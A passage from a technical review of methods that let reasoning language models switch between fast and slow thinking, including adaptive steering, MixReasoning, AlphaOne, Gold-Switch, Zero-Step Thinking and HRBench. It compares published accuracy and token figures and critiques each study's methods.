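Steering also worked better than cruder ways of changing the length of the reasoning. Steering toward fast reasoning was on average 8 to 11 points more accurate than cutting the reasoning off at the same length and forcing an answer. Appending "Wait" three times to the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions added about 5,300 tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

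### A signal from disagreement between layers

Lin and colleagues then vary the strength from token to token, using a signal from the layers themselves. Normally only the last layer's hidden state goes to the output layer, which turns it into probabilities for the next token. The team also sends early layers' states through the output layer, which shows what the network would predict if it stopped there. They measure how far this early prediction P is from the final prediction Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

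D = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where H is entropy and M is the average of the two sets of probabilities. A token's difficulty is the average of D over the chosen early layers.

Suppose that, on the school-trip problem, an early layer gives "3" a probability of 0.9 and "4" a probability of 0.1, while the last layer gives the reverse. The averaged distribution gives each token 0.5 and has an entropy of 1 bit. P and Q each have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so D = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both layers had strongly preferred "3", D would be close to zero. The divergence can therefore flag a token that was settled only in the later layers, even if the final prediction is fairly confident. Like entropy, it misses an error that the network makes early and never revises.

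Divergence was highest at words such as "Wait", "However", "equation" and "multiply", often at the start of an analysis or calculation. This supports the team's view that divergence indicates difficulty, but doesn't prove it, because a model may write "Wait" and reconsider a step when it doesn't need to.

The model slows down when a token's difficulty exceeds μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of difficulty over the previous eight tokens. The method uses λ = 2 for the smaller models and λ = 1.5 for the larger ones. If the last eight values alternate between 0.08 and 0.12, then μ = 0.10 and σ = 0.02, so with λ = 2 the threshold is 0.10 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.14. If the number of buses comes next and its difficulty is 0.20, the model slows down.

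The value 0.20 then replaces the oldest one, 0.08, which raises the mean to 0.115, the standard deviation to 0.037 and the threshold to about 0.19. If the next token has a difficulty of 0.18, it does not exceed the threshold, although it is harder than any token in the original window. The rule responds to a sudden rise in difficulty, so it may slow the model down only at the beginning of a long passage that is hard throughout.

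Each slowdown is brief. The method sets the strength to −4 when a token exceeds the threshold and adds 2 after every token that doesn't, up to a maximum of 4. After a single trigger, only the next two tokens get slow steering, at −4 and −2, and by the fifth the model is back at full speed. Two tokens may be enough if they start a phrase such as "let me check", which commits the model to a longer passage.

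### What adaptive steering gained

The table gives the average accuracy and token count over MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, calculated from the published results. The team sampled eight responses per question.

| Model | Unmodified | Always fast (s = 4) | Always slow (s = −4) | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 58.0%, 8,933 | 56.9%, 7,765 | 59.4%, 10,810 | 59.7%, 7,944 |
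| R1-Distill-32B | 69.1%, 7,993 | 64.5%, 5,845 | 71.8%, 10,516 | 69.8%, 6,843 |
| QwQ-32B | 75.7%, 10,438 | 76.1%, 9,423 | 77.8%, 11,465 | 76.7%, 9,822 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.7%, 11,596 | 73.6%, 10,868 | 75.0%, 12,396 | 75.3%, 11,026 |

Over all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, adaptive steering raised accuracy by an average of 1.26 points and cut tokens by 8.56%. These gains are small, but constant speeds can't match them. A random mixture of the always-fast version and the unmodified model using the same number of tokens would score 0.8 to 3.2 points lower.

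Constant slow steering was more accurate than adaptive steering in 10 of the 16 cases. With R1-Distill-32B on AIME 2024, it scored 73.8%, compared with 70.7% for adaptive steering, but used 53% more tokens. Its average accuracy was higher for both 32-billion-parameter models, while adaptive steering had a slightly higher average for the two smaller ones. If accuracy matters much more than token use, constant slow steering is probably the better choice for a large model.

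To test the signal, the team replaced it with a coin flip between s = 4 and s = −4 at each token the 7-billion-parameter model generated. Adaptive steering was 0.3 to 1.3 points more accurate than the coin flip and used 19–25% fewer tokens. But the coin flips average out to no steering, while the adaptive rule speeds up by default. A fairer control would slow down at random tokens, as often as the adaptive rule does.

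The threshold λ also has to be chosen carefully. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 lowered R1-Distill-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 70.7% to 64.4%, well below the unmodified model's 69.2%. The team reported this comparison for two of its test benchmarks, and if it used those results to choose λ, the main results are slightly too favourable. The team did not test adaptive steering on code, where constant fast steering lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 66.5% to 61.8%. That drop may be partly because the steering vectors come entirely from mathematics problems.

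The paper's abstract describes the method as having no additional cost, but the difficulty signal takes computation that a token count leaves out. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the method applies the output layer to seven early layers at every token. This layer has about 545 million weights, so the seven extra uses increase the computation per token by roughly half. Generation time should increase by much less, because the hardware can process all seven together.

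### MixReasoning: a steadier signal and a trained fast mode

*MixReasoning* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) averages its signal over 16 tokens because difficulty varies a lot from one token to the next. The signal is the model's confidence, defined as the average of −log p over the k most probable next tokens. This average is higher when one token dominates, because although that token's −log p is small, the others have tiny probabilities and therefore large values of −log p. With k = 2 and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69.

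The model switches to slow reasoning when its average confidence falls below a lower threshold, and back to fast when it rises above an upper one. The gap between the thresholds, and a minimum of 16 tokens in each mode, prevent rapid switching. When the model slows down, MixReasoning deletes the last 16 tokens and has the model rewrite them. If the model had just written "3 buses" with low confidence, it could correct the number during the rewrite, whereas Lin and colleagues' method would leave the number in place, and the model could only correct it later in the chain.

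MixReasoning's fast mode requires training because it uses a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise frozen model. Lu and colleagues trained the adapter on short, correct solutions to mathematics problems from a set of 40,000. The model reasons as usual when the adapter's strength is zero and writes concisely when the strength is higher. Ning and colleagues classify MixReasoning as training-free despite this adapter, and it saved no tokens in their common test. A steering vector could perhaps replace the adapter, though neither team tried this.

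In Lu and colleagues' own tests, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four benchmarks went from 77.4% to 78.3% with 27% fewer tokens. Using the concise mode throughout gave 62.7%. They also kept the two modes and changed only the rule for choosing between them, with these results on AIME 2024:

| When the model reasons slowly | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always (unmodified model) | 64.7% | 11,975 |
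| When average confidence is low | 67.3% | 8,873 |
| After words such as "Wait" | 60.2% | 9,083 |
| At random | 43.7% | 8,936 |
| When average confidence is high | 38.3% | 9,343 |

The random rule used almost the same number of tokens as the confidence rule but scored 24 points lower. This is strong evidence that it matters where in a chain the slow reasoning goes, at least on hard problems. On GSM8K's much easier problems, the gap was only 1.6 points.

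The small advantage over the unmodified model is less certain. Lu and colleagues stopped every response at 16,384 tokens. Lin and colleagues measured 75.0% for the unmodified Qwen3-8B on the same competition with a limit of 32,768 tokens, so the lower limit probably cut off some solutions that would have been right. A method that shortens the reasoning gains accuracy under such a limit just by finishing more often.

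### AlphaOne: slow first, then fast

*AlphaOne* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) follows a fixed schedule rather than a difficulty signal. It first measures the average length of a model's reasoning on ten questions from a benchmark, then multiplies that length by a factor α, usually 1.4. The result is the α-moment, the point at which the schedule switches from encouraging slow reasoning to ending it.

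Before the α-moment, AlphaOne may insert "wait" after each paragraph break, which tends to make the model reconsider. The probability of an insertion falls steadily from 1 to 0:

p = 1 − t/T,

where t is the number of tokens so far and T is the α-moment. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model on AMC23, the average was 3,303 tokens, so T is about 4,620. The probability is 0.75 after 1,155 tokens and 0.5 after 2,310. After the α-moment, whenever the model itself writes "wait", AlphaOne replaces the word with the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model moves on to its answer.

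The table shows averages over six benchmarks in mathematics, code and olympiad problems. The method s1 appends "wait" about twice near the end of the reasoning, while Chain of Draft prompts the model to use at most five words per step.

| Model | Unmodified | s1 | Chain of Draft | AlphaOne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 41.4%, 5,719 | 41.6%, 6,412 | 44.4%, 5,310 | 47.6%, 4,946 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 58.5%, 4,995 | 60.0%, 6,219 | 60.3%, 4,004 | 63.2%, 4,939 |
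| QwQ-32B | 62.7%, 3,239 | 63.3%, 3,442 | 64.8%, 2,845 | 68.0%, 2,811 |

AlphaOne raised average accuracy by 4.7 to 6.2 points. The smallest model's score on AIME 2024 still rose from 21.1% to 30.3% when 32 responses were drawn per question, so small samples don't explain the gains. But QwQ-32B did slightly worse on MATH-500 and Minerva Math, and it used 14% more tokens to achieve its large gain on code.

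The limit on response length is a bigger concern here than in the MixReasoning tests, because it was only 8,192 tokens. The unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 7,280 tokens on AIME 2024, so many of its responses must have been cut off before it could answer. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Lin and colleagues measured 52.5% on AIME 2024 for the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model, more than the 50.0% it reached with AlphaOne under the lower limit. AlphaOne's results therefore show how to use a short limit well, but may be weak evidence about models that have room to finish.

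The schedule often shortens reasoning, even though α = 1.4 suggests a longer period of it. For the smallest model, the α-moment came before the point where an unmodified response ends on average, on all six benchmarks. The forced ending was also essential. Without it, inserting "wait" lowered this model's accuracy on AMC23 from 57.5% to 47.5%, while the full method reached 70.0%. The inserted words make the model keep reasoning, an effect that Zhang and colleagues call slow thinking inertia. After AlphaOne inserted the end marker once, the model still kept reasoning on 75% of the AMC23 problems. Four insertions reduced this to 5%.

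The insertions still seem to help. In tests with a constant probability, a value of 0.1 did poorly, while a wide range of higher values did well. The choice of word also matters. On AMC23, "Hmm" and "Alternatively" worked about as well as "wait", but "However" lowered accuracy to 55.0%, slightly below the unmodified model.

### Why slow first might beat fast first

Zhang and colleagues compared their falling schedule with three others, including one in which the probability of "wait" rises from 0 to 1. The falling schedule was the most accurate on AMC23 and OlympiadBench. In an appendix, they name the rising schedule as best on AIME 2024 but also say this agrees with the main results, so it is probably a slip. They contrast their slow-to-fast order with human reasoning, in which the fast answer usually comes first. HDFlow and Synergy of Thoughts also begin fast and slow down only after a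 poor result.

One reason to begin slowly is that early choices affect everything that follows. If the model misreads the question or picks the wrong approach, fast and accurate arithmetic won't help. This is consistent with TrigReason, which uses a large model for the initial plan, and CogRouter, which reasons more deeply on its first steps.

The end of a long chain also tends to contribute less. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, split the 7-billion-parameter R1 model's MATH-500 chains at high-entropy words such as "wait" and "maybe", removed the last segment and had the model answer from the rest. This removed 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four segments removed 67.4% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. A method can't use these cuts directly, because the last segment can't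 be identified until the chain is finished, but the results suggest that late checking is often redundant.

A fixed schedule also doesn't depend on detecting a mistake, so the model can still switch to slow reasoning when it is confident but wrong. AlphaOne makes the model reconsider early whether or not anything looks wrong.

However, the comparison of schedules is somewhat biased against the fast-first order. The rising schedule inserts "wait" most often just before the α-moment, when AlphaOne starts intervening to end the reasoning. It therefore creates the most inertia just when the reasoning is supposed to end, and the limit of 8,192 tokens leaves the model little room to recover. A fast-first schedule with a gentler ending might do better.

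The two orders also serve different purposes. HDFlow starts fast so that it can answer easy questions without slow reasoning, whereas AlphaOne only rearranges the slow reasoning in a chain that the model would write anyway. A system could try a short answer first and, if that fails a check, start a long chain that begins with slow reasoning.

The need for slow reasoning probably doesn't decline steadily over a long chain. On AIME 2024, MixReasoning's confidence rule switched modes 66 times and kept Qwen3-8B in slow reasoning for 54% of its tokens, which suggests that hard passages are spread through the solution. None of these teams compared switching on a schedule with switching on a difficulty signal, using the same models and token limit.

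### Data and access each method needs

| Method | Preparation | Control needed while the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening with "To" | Finding the words that open the model's short responses | Writing the first word of the reasoning |
| Mid-Think | Finding the opening word in the model's training examples | Writing the start of the response, including its reasoning markers |
| Constant steering | About 6,000 pairs of fast and slow solutions from each model | Changing hidden states |
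| Adaptive steering | The same pairs, plus competition problems for choosing the early layers | Reading and changing hidden states |
| MixReasoning | An adapter trained on short solutions, and two thresholds | Reading token probabilities and changing the adapter's strength |
| AlphaOne | Average reasoning length on ten questions per benchmark | Inserting and replacing words in the reasoning |

Steering and MixReasoning require access to the model's internals, so in practice they are limited to developers and people who run open models themselves. Mid-Think, AlphaOne and the opening words work on text alone, but people who use a model through a service can apply them only if the service lets them edit the reasoning.

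The text-based methods also depend on behavior that a model learned in training. Zhang and colleagues warn that future models may not respond to "wait" as current ones do. Applying a steering vector doesn't require fixed trigger words, but Lin and colleagues relied on the opening word to produce the fast solutions from which they extracted their vector.

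## HRBench and Zero-Step Thinking: switching methods under common tests

Most switching methods have been tested on different models and benchmarks, so their results are hard to compare. Two studies ran many methods under the same conditions. Zero-Step Thinking covers only query-level switching, while HRBench compares query-level switching with methods that answer fast first and switch to slow reasoning if the answer looks doubtful.

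### Why choosing before reasoning is harder than stopping early

A reasoning model can save tokens by skipping its chain of thought or by stopping it once it has enough to answer, which researchers call early exit. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) treats skipping as early exit at the very beginning. Early-exit methods repeatedly check whether the question and the reasoning so far are enough for an answer, and query-level methods make the same check once, before any reasoning.

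To make the model skip its reasoning, the team fills the reasoning section with a stand-in sentence saying that the model has finished thinking, then closes the section. The sentence is the same for every question, so it adds no information about any particular one. On the school-trip problem, an early-exit method could check whether the model had already rounded 3.25 buses up to four, while a query-level method has only a short question about familiar objects to work from.

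Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured the effect of this handicap. They tested six reasoning models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and code, sampling 16 chains of thought per question. They cut each chain roughly every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. From these measurements they calculated the best possible result for three kinds of decision, assuming a method always decides correctly. Full reasoning scored 72.3% on average.

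| What the method decides | Reasoning tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, for each question | 71.4% | about 73% |
| A token limit, for each question | 35.0% | about 76% |
| A stopping point, for each chain | 14.2% | about 81% |

The finding here is the size of the gaps between rows. Their order was guaranteed, because a limit of zero or a very high limit reproduces the first kind of decision, and free stopping reproduces any limit. Even a perfect choice between full reasoning and none saves only 29% of the reasoning tokens at equal accuracy, and can raise accuracy by less than a point. One reason is that the share of tokens that came after a chain had reached its best accuracy differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two chains for the same question, and no method can predict that difference from the question.

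The last row is probably too optimistic. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at every cut, estimates from 16 answers per cut would vary by about 12 points, and the best of 33 independent estimates would be around 75% by luck. This affects the first row much less, since it compares only two options per question and averages each over 256 answers.

### Prompts against internal signals

Tan and colleagues took methods designed for early exit and applied them before the first step of reasoning. They used three sizes of DeepSeek's distilled R1 model and four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Two of their nine baselines always or never reason. Four others use prompts:

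- FlashThink has a separate language model judge whether the stand-in sentence is enough to solve the question.
- Pre-Judge has the reasoning model state whether the question needs slow thinking.
- PromptConf has the model choose one of ten levels of confidence.
- Dynasor-CoT has the model give three immediate answers and measures how many agree.

The remaining three methods use internal signals. ProbeConf is a small network that predicts from the model's hidden state whether a fast answer would be right. DEER uses the model's average confidence in the tokens of an immediate answer, and the last method uses the entropy of those tokens.

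The table shows the published results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four benchmarks. The last column again estimates the accuracy of a random mixture of the two modes that uses as many tokens as the method.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 68.2% | 7,315 | – |
| Never reason | 52.9% | 772 | – |
| PromptConf | 58.7% | 3,715 | 59.8% |
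| Dynasor-CoT | 63.2% | 5,672 | 64.4% |
| Pre-Judge | 65.1% | 6,598 | 66.5% |
| ProbeConf | 69.4% | 6,140 | 65.4% |
| DEER | 68.2% | 7,065 | 67.6% |
| Entropy | 68.2% | 6,213 | 65.6% |

FlashThink is missing because it chose reasoning for every question, reasonably, since the stand-in sentence solves nothing. The other three prompt-based methods did slightly worse than chance, while all three internal signals did better. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's internal state holds more information about which mode it needs than the model can put into words.

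The lead of the internal signals is less secure than the table suggests. The team picked their thresholds by hand to give the best results on the test questions. When it tried a range of thresholds on this model, even ProbeConf sometimes fell below random choice. ProbeConf also needs a trained network. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, but every AIME percentage in the results is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so the team seems to have used only 15. One problem is then worth 1.7 points in the averages above, more than ProbeConf's whole lead over constant reasoning. (The entropy method's AIME token count is also identical for two different models, so one of the two is probably a copying error.)

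Results depended heavily on model size. With 1.5 billion parameters, every method that ever chose the fast mode at least matched the random mixture, and PromptConf beat it by more than four points. With 32 billion, the fast and slow modes performed similarly. Skipping the reasoning section left average accuracy within 1.5 points but increased tokens by 11%, because the model often reasoned at length in its answer instead. Choosing the fast mode therefore saved no tokens on average.

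Confidence was also badly calibrated on GPQA Diamond, where the 7-billion-parameter model got only 19.2% right without reasoning. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so some responses probably contained no readable choice. Dynasor-CoT's agreement scores were off by an average of 64 percentage points, and with accuracy this low, nearly all of that error must be overconfidence.

### What a router should predict

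All these signals estimate whether the fast answer will be right, but routing should depend on how much reasoning would raise the chance of a right answer. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time without reasoning and 32% with it, and a second problem 60% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. A router that ranks problems by confidence in the fast answer would send the first to the slow mode before the second, although reasoning helps far more on the second.

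*Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a router that predicts this gain directly. The paper compares the accuracy and token use of both modes on training questions, and the router turns reasoning on only when the expected benefit exceeds a threshold. Only the router needs training, not the answering model.

Trained routers still fall well short of a perfect router. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) combines questions that need no extended reasoning with questions that do, and scores models on both. With Qwen3, a trained router scored 46.9, while a perfect one would have scored 61.2. The trained router used an average of 876 reasoning tokens on the easy questions, where the perfect router used none. It solved 41.7% of the hard questions, compared with 45.9% for the perfect router.

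### Gold-Switch: a fast mode stored as a small add-on

Routing between a reasoning model and an ordinary one means keeping both in memory. Lee, Kwon and Hwang (2025), in *Gold-Switch*, store only the reasoning model and a compact add-on that makes it behave more like the ordinary one. The method works when the two models share an architecture and a common ancestor:

1. For each layer, it subtracts the reasoning model's weights from the ordinary model's.
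2. It breaks the difference into components with singular value decomposition, which ranks them by size.
3. It keeps only the largest components, which hold around 40% of the difference by sum of squares, and stores them as two thin matrices.
4. For questions that a classifier rates as easy, it adds the product of these matrices to the reasoning model's weights. For hard questions, it leaves the weights alone.

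The thin matrices save memory. A layer of 5,000 by 5,000 weights contains 25 million numbers, while two matrices of 5,000 by 275 together contain 2.75 million, or 11% as many. Building the add-on for a 32-billion-parameter model required no training and took under an hour on one graphics processor. The classifier, however, is a trained model, which Lee and colleagues took from an earlier router called RouteLLM.

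The table shows results with QwQ-32B as the reasoning model and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the ordinary one. Size and time are relative to QwQ.

| Set-up | Size | GSM8K | Time on GSM8K | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ alone | 1.00 | 96.2% | 1.00 | 66.7% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary model alone | 1.00 | 94.2% | 0.17 | 13.3% | 45.5% |
| RouteLLM, with both models | 2.00 | 93.8% | 0.61 | 66.7% | 62.1% |
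| Add-on always active | 1.11 | 95.5% | 0.18 | 16.7% | 42.9% |
| Gold-Switch | 1.11 | 95.8% | 0.37 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

Gold-Switch did about as well as routing between two models and needed a ninth of the extra memory. It also shortened QwQ's responses, which filling in the reasoning section with a stand-in thought failed to do. That method left QwQ's time on GSM8K almost unchanged (a ratio of 0.98), much as Tan and colleagues found with their 32-billion-parameter model.

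With the add-on always active, QwQ solved 16.7% of the AIME problems, barely more than the ordinary model, so the add-on evidently removed most of the useful reasoning. This contradicts the team's description of it as removing overthinking while preserving reasoning. On GSM8K, leaving the add-on active scored 0.3 points lower than switching and took half as long. Switching is therefore worthwhile for a mixture of easy and hard questions, but only if the classifier can tell them apart. It did this well for competition problems but less well for science. With DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 model, switching lowered the GPQA score from 65.1% to 56.6%.

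For that model, Gold-Switch also raised measured accuracy on GSM8K from 88.7% to 92.3%, probably because shorter responses fit under the token limit. Lee and colleagues stopped these responses at about 2,000 tokens. The same model scored 95.8% in the tests by Tan and colleagues, who allowed 16,384.

Lee and colleagues also tried adding the matrices at partial strength, which could have let them adjust speed gradually, as with the steering vectors of Lin and colleagues. Intermediate strengths sometimes made responses longer than either full strength or zero, so the final method turns the matrices fully on or off.

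### Three families of methods in HRBench

HRBench, which Ning and colleagues published in May 2026, tests hybrid-reasoning models, so the fast and slow modes are settings of one model. The six models range from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi K2.5, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. The five benchmarks are MATH-500 and AIME 2025 for mathematics, GPQA Diamond for science, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces for programming. Ning and colleagues built a training-free version of each of three approaches:

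- **Prompting.** An instruction tells the model to judge the difficulty of the problem, reason little or not at all if it is simple, and reason thoroughly if it is complex.
- **Routing.** The same model first reads the problem with reasoning off and chooses full reasoning, no reasoning, or a budget of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. A second call then solves the problem in that mode.
- **Escalation.** The model answers with reasoning off. If the answer shows signs of uncertainty, the method discards it and starts again with full reasoning. One version looks for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and another looks for tokens with high entropy.

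Escalation switches the mode of the whole answer, as HDFlow and DART do, although the paper calls it token-level control because the signal comes from individual words or tokens. None of the three approaches redoes just one step, so HRBench doesn't test step-level switching.

### Results for Qwen3.5-9B

The table gives accuracy and output tokens in thousands. The paper's average accuracies are ten points too low in every row, apparently by mistake, so the last column gives recalculated averages. The error doesn't affect the gaps between rows.

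| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 85.0%, 9.1 | 70.0%, 23.1 | 54.5%, 15.9 | 21.6%, 16.1 | 23.5%, 17.6 | 50.9%, 16.4 |
| No reasoning | 86.8%, 1.7 | 53.3%, 12.8 | 53.0%, 3.1 | 35.9%, 5.0 | 32.8%, 4.8 | 52.4%, 5.5 |
| Prompting | 85.4%, 6.5 | 80.0%, 20.2 | 63.1%, 12.2 | 29.9%, 11.7 | 29.5%, 11.2 | 57.6%, 12.4 |
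| Routing | 85.8%, 6.2 | 73.3%, 22.4 | 52.0%, 11.1 | 29.9%, 15.1 | 29.2%, 16.8 | 54.0%, 14.3 |
| Escalation, keywords | 86.2%, 7.8 | 60.0%, 32.2 | 52.5%, 15.0 | 37.1%, 17.2 | 35.8%, 18.6 | 54.3%, 18.2 |
| Escalation, entropy | 84.8%, 11.1 | 63.3%, 32.7 | 55.6%, 18.4 | 43.1%, 20.8 | 32.2%, 23.0 | 55.8%, 21.2 |

Prompting did best on average and used 24% fewer tokens than full reasoning. Its 17-question lead on GPQA Diamond is harder to attribute to chance than its three-problem lead on AIME. Routing used about 12% fewer tokens than full reasoning, while both forms of escalation used more.

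The strangest HRBench results are for full reasoning on code. Turning reasoning off raised Qwen3.5-9B's LiveCodeBench accuracy from 21.6% to 35.9%, whereas in the Mid-Think experiments it made the older Qwen3-8B much less accurate on LiveCodeBench. The Qwen3.5-9B model card, on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 9B* page, reports 65.6% on LiveCodeBench and 81.7% on GPQA Diamond, compared with HRBench's 21.6% and 54.5%. The 44-point gap on LiveCodeBench is too large to ignore, although the two evaluations may have used different questions.

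Two settings could explain much of it. The model card recommends some randomness in choosing tokens, with a penalty to prevent endless repetition, and up to 81,920 output tokens for competition problems. Ning and colleagues always took the most probable token and capped output at 32,768. The cap can't be the whole explanation, because responses averaged 16,100 tokens, so at most half can have reached it, and probably far fewer did.

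The team's reimplementation of s1 caps reasoning at 16,384 tokens, after which the model has to answer. It scored 43.7% on LiveCodeBench, twice the score of unrestricted reasoning, while using nearly the same number of tokens on average. Many of the unrestricted responses may therefore have repeated themselves without ever producing a program. In any case, full reasoning is an unusually weak baseline here, and any method that reasons less will seem to improve on it.

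This undermines the paper's finding that the best approach depends on the domain, with prompting best for mathematics and science and escalation best for code. Compared with full reasoning on the two programming benchmarks, escalation by keywords was 13.9 points more accurate, but no reasoning was 11.8 points more accurate and used about a quarter as many tokens as escalation. On the other three benchmarks, full reasoning averaged 69.8%, prompting 76.2% and routing 70.4%. Both versions of escalation scored below full reasoning, at 66.2% and 67.9%.

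### How often the fast answer was thrown away

HDFlow's formula for token use shows why escalation saved no tokens. A fast answer takes 5,500 tokens on average and a slow one 16,400. The signals take almost no computation, so escalation saves tokens only if it redoes fewer than 1 − 5.5/16.4, or 66%, of the fast answers. If the redone questions took an average number of tokens, the token counts imply that the keyword version redid about 77% of the answers and the entropy version about 96%.

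The triggers are too sensitive. The entropy version escalates once three tokens exceed a low entropy threshold, however long the answer is, so in a 5,500-token response about one token in 1,800 is enough. The keyword list includes "perhaps", "to clarify" and "in other words", which people and models also use when nothing is wrong. A fair test of escalation would need a signal that accepts most easy answers, as HDFlow's own check did on BBH.

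The entropy version's accuracy is also puzzling. Restarting with full reasoning should give the same result as using full reasoning from the start, particularly if the model always takes the most probable token. Yet on LiveCodeBench, this version redid nearly every problem and scored 43.1%, compared with 21.6% for full reasoning. On AIME, it redid all 30 problems and solved two fewer than full reasoning did. Ning and colleagues explain the AIME failures by saying the trigger comes too late, after the model has committed to a wrong approach. That would make sense if the model continued from its first attempt, but not if the method discards it. Either the runs differed in some way the paper doesn't describe, or the same settings gave quite different results from run to run.

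The routing results raise a similar doubt. On GPQA Diamond, the router sent 93% of questions to reasoning and still scored slightly below full reasoning. Ning and colleagues conclude that routing can't help here because the model can't answer these questions in either mode. But when they turned extended reasoning off and used Sketch-of-Thought, a prompt for concise reasoning, the model scored 69.7% on the same questions with 3,200 tokens. It could therefore answer many more of them than it did in either standard mode.

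### Changes with model size

The ranking of the three approaches varied by model. With Qwen3.5-2B, they were within a point of each other. Routing was generally the least accurate, though it was still competitive on Kimi K2.5.

The table shows the change in tokens compared with full reasoning for the two approaches that choose a mode before answering.

| Model | Prompting | Routing |
|---|---|---|
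| Qwen3.5-2B | +10% | no saving |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −24% | −13% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −39% | −45% |
| Kimi K2.5 (1.1 trillion) | −17% | −17% |

The smallest model may be bad at judging difficulty or following the instruction. Token savings don't rise steadily with size, and the models come from different developers with different reasoning controls. Seed-OSS, from ByteDance, can track its own token budget as it reasons, which could explain its large savings just as well as its size. Ning and colleagues write that escalation uses extra tokens at every size, but in their results it used fewer tokens than full reasoning on Seed-OSS.

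### What training added

Ning and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, or its router, in three ways: on examples of short correct answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, up to 0.5 more if it was short, and 0 for a wrong answer, however short.

Training mainly taught the models when to reason less. Compared with the training-free versions, reinforcement learning cut tokens by 65% for routing, 31% for prompting and 23% for escalation. Average accuracy for prompting and routing changed by less than a point with every form of training. Training on pairs gave the best accuracy in each family, by a small margin.

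Routing improved most, cutting token use from 14,300 to 5,000, although the team trained only the router, not the answering model. On AIME, the trained router used 7,100 tokens per problem, while the model used 12,800 with reasoning off and 23,100 with it on. The router probably relied on its third option, reasoning within a budget, because choosing only between on and off could hardly produce so low a figure. This fits the larger potential that Guan and colleagues calculated for token limits.

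The hardest comparison for the trained router is with never reasoning, which uses about as many tokens and needs no router. The router averaged 54.6%, and the model without reasoning averaged 52.4%. The entire difference comes from AIME, where the router solved six more problems. The router did worse than no reasoning on both programming benchmarks, by 5.4 and 3.4 points, and was within a point of it on the other two benchmarks. All of the router's training problems came from mathematics, and full reasoning did poorly on code, which would have lowered the score of any router that chose it there.

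The AIME scores are also odd, because all four versions within each family solved exactly the same number of problems (24, 22 and 19 out of 30), even as the tokens fell by up to 68%. This could happen with so few problems, but it is a reason to check the trained versions' accuracy on a larger set.

Reinforcement learning can also leave a model using only one mode. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes this as routing collapse. If one mode earns slightly more reward, the model tries it more often, training strengthens it further, and eventually the model stops using the others. The paper's remedy is to force the model to use every mode at the start, cap the length of each, and penalise an unbalanced mix. A training-free router can't collapse in this way, although one that sends 93% of questions to the same mode also makes little use of the others.

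### Methods rebuilt for the common test

The team also reimplemented twelve published methods on Qwen3.5-9B. The averages below again correct the ten-point error, and the last column compares token use with that of full reasoning.

| Method | Average accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RASC | 63.4% | +406% |
| Budget-Guidance | 61.4% | −24% |
| TALE | 61.1% | −21% |
| s1 | 57.6% | about the same |
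| DEER | 55.8% | −1% |
| MixReasoning | 55.6% | +20% |
| AdaptThink | 55.0% | −21% |
| DynaThink | 54.1% | −33% |
| HDFlow | 53.7% | −18% |
| ADR | 53.6% | −15% |
| Sketch-of-Thought | 52.9% | −78% |
| Chain of Draft | 44.0% | −80% |

RASC, which samples up to eight full solutions and favours consistent, short ones, was the most accurate but used five times as many tokens as full reasoning. Budget-Guidance and TALE offer the best balance of accuracy and token use. Both put a token budget in the prompt, and TALE has the model estimate its own. The budget works more as a hint than a limit, since Budget-Guidance suggested 512 tokens and the model wrote 12,400 on average. Both methods may also have benefited from the weak baseline, because a model prompted to be brief is more likely to finish.

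Several rebuilt methods differ from the originals in ways that matter for granularity. The rebuilt HDFlow uses rules to estimate difficulty from the question, then turns reasoning on or off without drafting or checking an answer. The rebuilt MixReasoning writes a whole answer and starts again if entropy is high, so its extra tokens are not evidence against changing speed within a chain. The rebuilt DynaThink lacks the original's voting and step tests.

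Fitting every method to one model's reasoning switch simplified the methods but made the comparison possible. The scores for these three methods therefore apply to Ning and colleagues' versions and can't be used to confirm or refute the original papers' results. The benchmark also consists of single questions with checkable answers. The team notes that it doesn't cover agents, for which a poor choice of mode at one step can affect all later steps.
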